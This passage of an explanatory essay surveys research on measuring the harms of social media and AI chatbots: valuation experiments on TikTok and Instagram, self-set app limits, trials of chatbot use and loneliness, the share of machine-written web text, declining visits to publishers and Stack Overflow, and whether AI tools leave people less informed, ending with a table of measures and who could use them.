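1. **Leaving alone.** Everyone else stays. TikTok users wanted $55 on average, and Instagram users $47.
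2. **Leaving when others may leave too.** The researchers also offer money to every other participating student at the university. The averages fell to $39 and $37, because an app is worth less with fewer friends on it.
3. **Deciding for everyone.** The student chooses whether to switch off the accounts of all participating students, including their own. TikTok users would now *pay* $24 on average, and Instagram users $6.

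The students had good reason to answer truthfully. In the first situation, a computer would draw a random offer for one student at each university. A student who said she would leave for $40 would receive $60 if the computer drew $60. Asking for more could not raise her payment, but it could lose her the offer.

The answers fit together if a world without TikTok counts as zero. The average user puts the present situation, in which everyone uses it, at minus $24. She wants $55 to leave alone, so being the only one off TikTok must be worth $55 less, or minus $79. She stays because minus $24 is better than minus $79. (This is only approximate, since some students would have stayed on the app even in the third situation.)

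This weakens the argument that use proves consent. Her daily use shows that she prefers being on TikTok to being left out of it, but she may still wish it did not exist. In Mill's terms, she may find it only endurable. A judge would probably still find consent, because nobody forced or deceived her and much of the pressure comes from her friends.

A social media company can add to the pressure to stay on its app. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues note in *Product market traps in social media* (2026) that TikTok hides comments on videos, and X hides full threads, from people without accounts. Among users who wished the app did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. As a check, the economists ran the same experiment on map apps, which users still valued when the whole group would lose them. This makes it less likely that the method,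 or a general dislike of technology companies, produced the social media result.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the pattern. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. The final samples contained 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, mostly women, with an average age of about 21. The answers also depended on the question. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for everyone to take four weeks off, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without the app. For Instagram users, the figures were 46% and 57%. Some of the economists have also founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together.

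The people with the clearest complaint may be those who never joined. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83% would pay something for the others to leave. They consented to nothing, but they have no dealings with the company and no injury a court would recognise. A tax on use could help them, and the economists think some small tax would improve welfare among the students they studied. But the tax would make the app less valuable to people who enjoy it, and companies might pay users to cancel out its effect. The economists see a stronger case for restricting features that make staying off the app unpleasant.

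### Time beyond a person's own plan

A person can also spend longer on an app than she intended, whatever her friends do. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The economists paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that use is partly a habit.

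Other participants could set daily limits, which took effect the next day and blocked an app once its limit was reached. Nobody paid them to do this, but 89% set limits, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People who pay to limit their own phone use presumably expect to want more of it later than they want now.

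The economists used these results in a model of how habits and lapses of self-control build on each other. They estimated that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no problems with self-control. This estimate depends heavily on the model, since it is more than twice the reduction that the limits produced. Estimated excess use was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

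Allcott and colleagues estimate the monetary loss from unplanned use at $4.62 a person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. That is about 28 cents for each unplanned hour. The figure is low because an hour of scrolling has some value even to someone who meant to stop. At this rate, half an hour of unplanned use a day would come to about $50 a year, a tenth of the statutory damages for one unlawful automated call.

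People can overuse a product and still benefit from it, and the three economists cite estimates that single platforms are worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to Americans. But these estimates normally assume that everyone else stays on the platform. For TikTok, the estimate was a gain of $55 with that assumption and a loss of $24 without it.

The volunteers in the 2020 experiment were all adults, they took part during the pandemic, and the researchers helped them set their limits. Short videos have since become much more common. Weighting the results to match the national population raised the estimated effect, so the unweighted average may understate the effect for the country as a whole.

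A lawsuit over a lost hour has to prove what the user would have chosen on reflection, and a limit the user set the day before is good evidence of that. The high take-up also suggests that a statute making such limits binding would reach many adults, if apps prompted them to set one. Most built-in tools, such as Apple's Screen Time, let users override a limit at once, so a legislature would have to say when an override counts as a change of mind. The experimental app made some users wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes before overriding a limit. A delay gives the temptation time to pass but still lets people use an app they need.

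This approach would not help people who never set a limit, and Allcott and colleagues expect teenagers to have little interest in setting one. It also cannot identify which features are at fault, because entertaining and addictive features both increase the time people spend. The difference is whether users would want the feature if they chose in advance.

### A few minutes a day with a chatbot

Surveys often find that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than others, but this may be because lonely people turn to chatbots more. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month survey in four English-speaking countries that found signs that loneliness and chatbot use influence each other. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with people and, as a result, lower well-being. Surveys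 repeated over time can show which change came first, but something else, such as a divorce, could cause both. Trials avoid this problem by randomly assigning who uses a chatbot.

One of the largest early trials produced both experimental and correlational evidence, which are easily confused. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks, by text or by voice, on different kinds of topic. The assignments made no significant difference to loneliness or to contact with other people. Participants who used the chatbot more did worse, but this is only a correlation because they chose how much to use it. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and participants used it for only about five minutes a day on average.

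In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion app Replika or, in the control group, playing word games. The researchers found no significant overall effect on social health, though a trial of that size could easily miss a small one.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closest to measuring attention capture. They adjusted the inner workings of an open-weight model to make versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to relationship-seeking, and 2,028 British adults talked to one of them for four weeks. People rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by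 the twentieth. Users of the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and their emotional and social health was no better. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The friendlier versions led to roughly one additional such case for every 23 users.

A much larger French trial found harm. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, researchers followed 12,365 adults and asked half of them to hold personal conversations with a chatbot for 28 days. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ate more meals alone and saw friends and family less than the control group. Fréget, Reshef and Senik report in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* that loneliness and depressive feelings rose and life satisfaction fell. A trial this large can detect very small changes, so the direction of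 the effects is better evidence that the harm is real than that it is serious.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for either one day or two weeks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. A change of that size would take someone of average loneliness from being lonelier than 50% of people to being lonelier than about 46%. Mood and wider well-being did not change significantly.

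Most participants in that trial used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help. The drop in loneliness did not depend on how many minutes a day a person had previously used ChatGPT, so hours of use may be a poor measure of the harm. Participants knew they had given up ChatGPT, which may have affected their answers.

However, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Findings may differ partly because short conversations can help without the benefit lasting. The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according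 to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

Requiring people to use a chatbot for hours a day would be hard to justify ethically, and none of these trials did so. They therefore provide no direct evidence about the heaviest users, or about children like those in the lawsuits against Character.AI. A regulator could use the results to set defaults for millions of people, since a small average effect matters at that scale, but a court could not use an average of 0.10 standard deviations to decide whether a chatbot had made a particular person ill.

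### How much of the web machines write

The most direct measure of a changing information environment is the share of new text that machines produce. In a widely quoted 2025 estimate, Graphite, a search marketing firm, ran detection software on 65,000 English-language articles from a public web archive. It counted an article as AI-generated if the software attributed more than half of the text to AI. The share counted as AI-generated reached about half by late 2024 and then levelled off.

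Graphite tested the software on articles from before ChatGPT and found that it wrongly flagged about 4% as AI-written. Errors of that size would change the estimate by only a couple of points, but the software may miss more text from newer models. The definition of an AI-written article matters more. Ahrefs, another search marketing company, examined 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025 and found that 74% contained some AI-written text, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written.

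Neither figure shows whether the articles were wrong or whether anyone read them. Graphite also found that people wrote about 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's results. Machine-written text can be accurate, such as a translated weather report. A regulator could use the share of machine-written articles as an early warning, particularly for search results, but a levy on machine-written pages would apply to good and bad ones alike.

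### Fewer visits

The decline in visits to the sites that supply information is easier to count. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it did not. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits. Some of the gap may be due to the type of question, since Google shows summaries more often for questions that a paragraph can answer.

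Chartbeat, which measures traffic for news sites, found that Google sent publishers about a third fewer visits in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that people were viewing about 8% fewer Wikipedia pages than in the same months of 2024. Social media and changes to search rankings may account for part of both declines.

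The best evidence on cause is for Stack Overflow, the programmers' forum. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little help. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these forums within six months of ChatGPT's release. Many programmers probably got good answers faster, but those answers stayed in private conversations, where the next person with the same problem could not find them.

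Counts of lost visits could help divide the proceeds of a levy among publishers. They are a poor basis for a reader's claim, because a reader who gets a correct answer without visiting the newspaper loses out only later, if the newspaper can no longer afford to report.

### Whether people are worse informed

Sceptics argue that fears about misinformation go far beyond the evidence. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on social media and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small group that already wants it. Allen and colleagues (2020) estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of what Americans read, watched and listened to each day. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that people will not read more falsehoods just because generative AI makes them cheaper to produce, since more are already available than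 people care to read.

AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, randomly assigned people to research political issues with a chatbot or by searching the web. Both groups' knowledge improved by about the same amount.

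These trials tested chatbots on questions that the researchers had chosen. In a 2025 study led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists in 18 countries judged about 3,000 chatbot answers to news questions and found a significant problem in 45%, most often with sources. Newer models may do better, and the study did not measure what readers went on to believe. In tests with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

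The sceptics have the stronger argument about falsehoods, at least for the average person. Their figures are less informative about variety and about facts that nobody reports, such as a council's overspending after the local paper has closed. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) detected this kind of loss by studying American newspaper closures. Local governments afterwards paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more interest on their borrowing, probably because lenders expected less scrutiny of their spending. On a $10 million loan, that is $5,000 to $11,000 a year. AI did not cause those closures, but the method would work whatever the cause.

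| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves out | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of leaving alone or together | Whether users wish an app did not exist | Children, and any one user's loss | A regulator of design; a levy only with broader data |
| Limits that users set | Time beyond a user's own plan | People who set no limit | A regulator; a court if a statute made limits binding |
| Chatbot trials | Average effects of light use, or of stopping | The heaviest users and children | A regulator |
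| Share of machine-written text | Changes in supply | Accuracy and readership | A regulator, as a warning |
| Visits to sources | Lost audiences | What people learned elsewhere | A levy, to share out its proceeds |
| Tests of knowledge | What people learn from a tool | Facts that no one reports any more | A regulator |
| Borrowing costs after closures | The price of less scrutiny | Harm to people rather than budgets | A levy or fund for local news |

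Researchers still lack an experiment that changes what people see in daily life and then tests what they know. They could pay a random group to switch off AI summaries and chatbots for two months, as Zhao and colleagues did for two weeks, and then test both that group and a control group on national news, health advice and their own council. Platforms' internal records, which European researchers can now request under the Digital Services Act, could show what each group had read. A public agency that repeated the test every year would also learn whether the control group's scores were falling.
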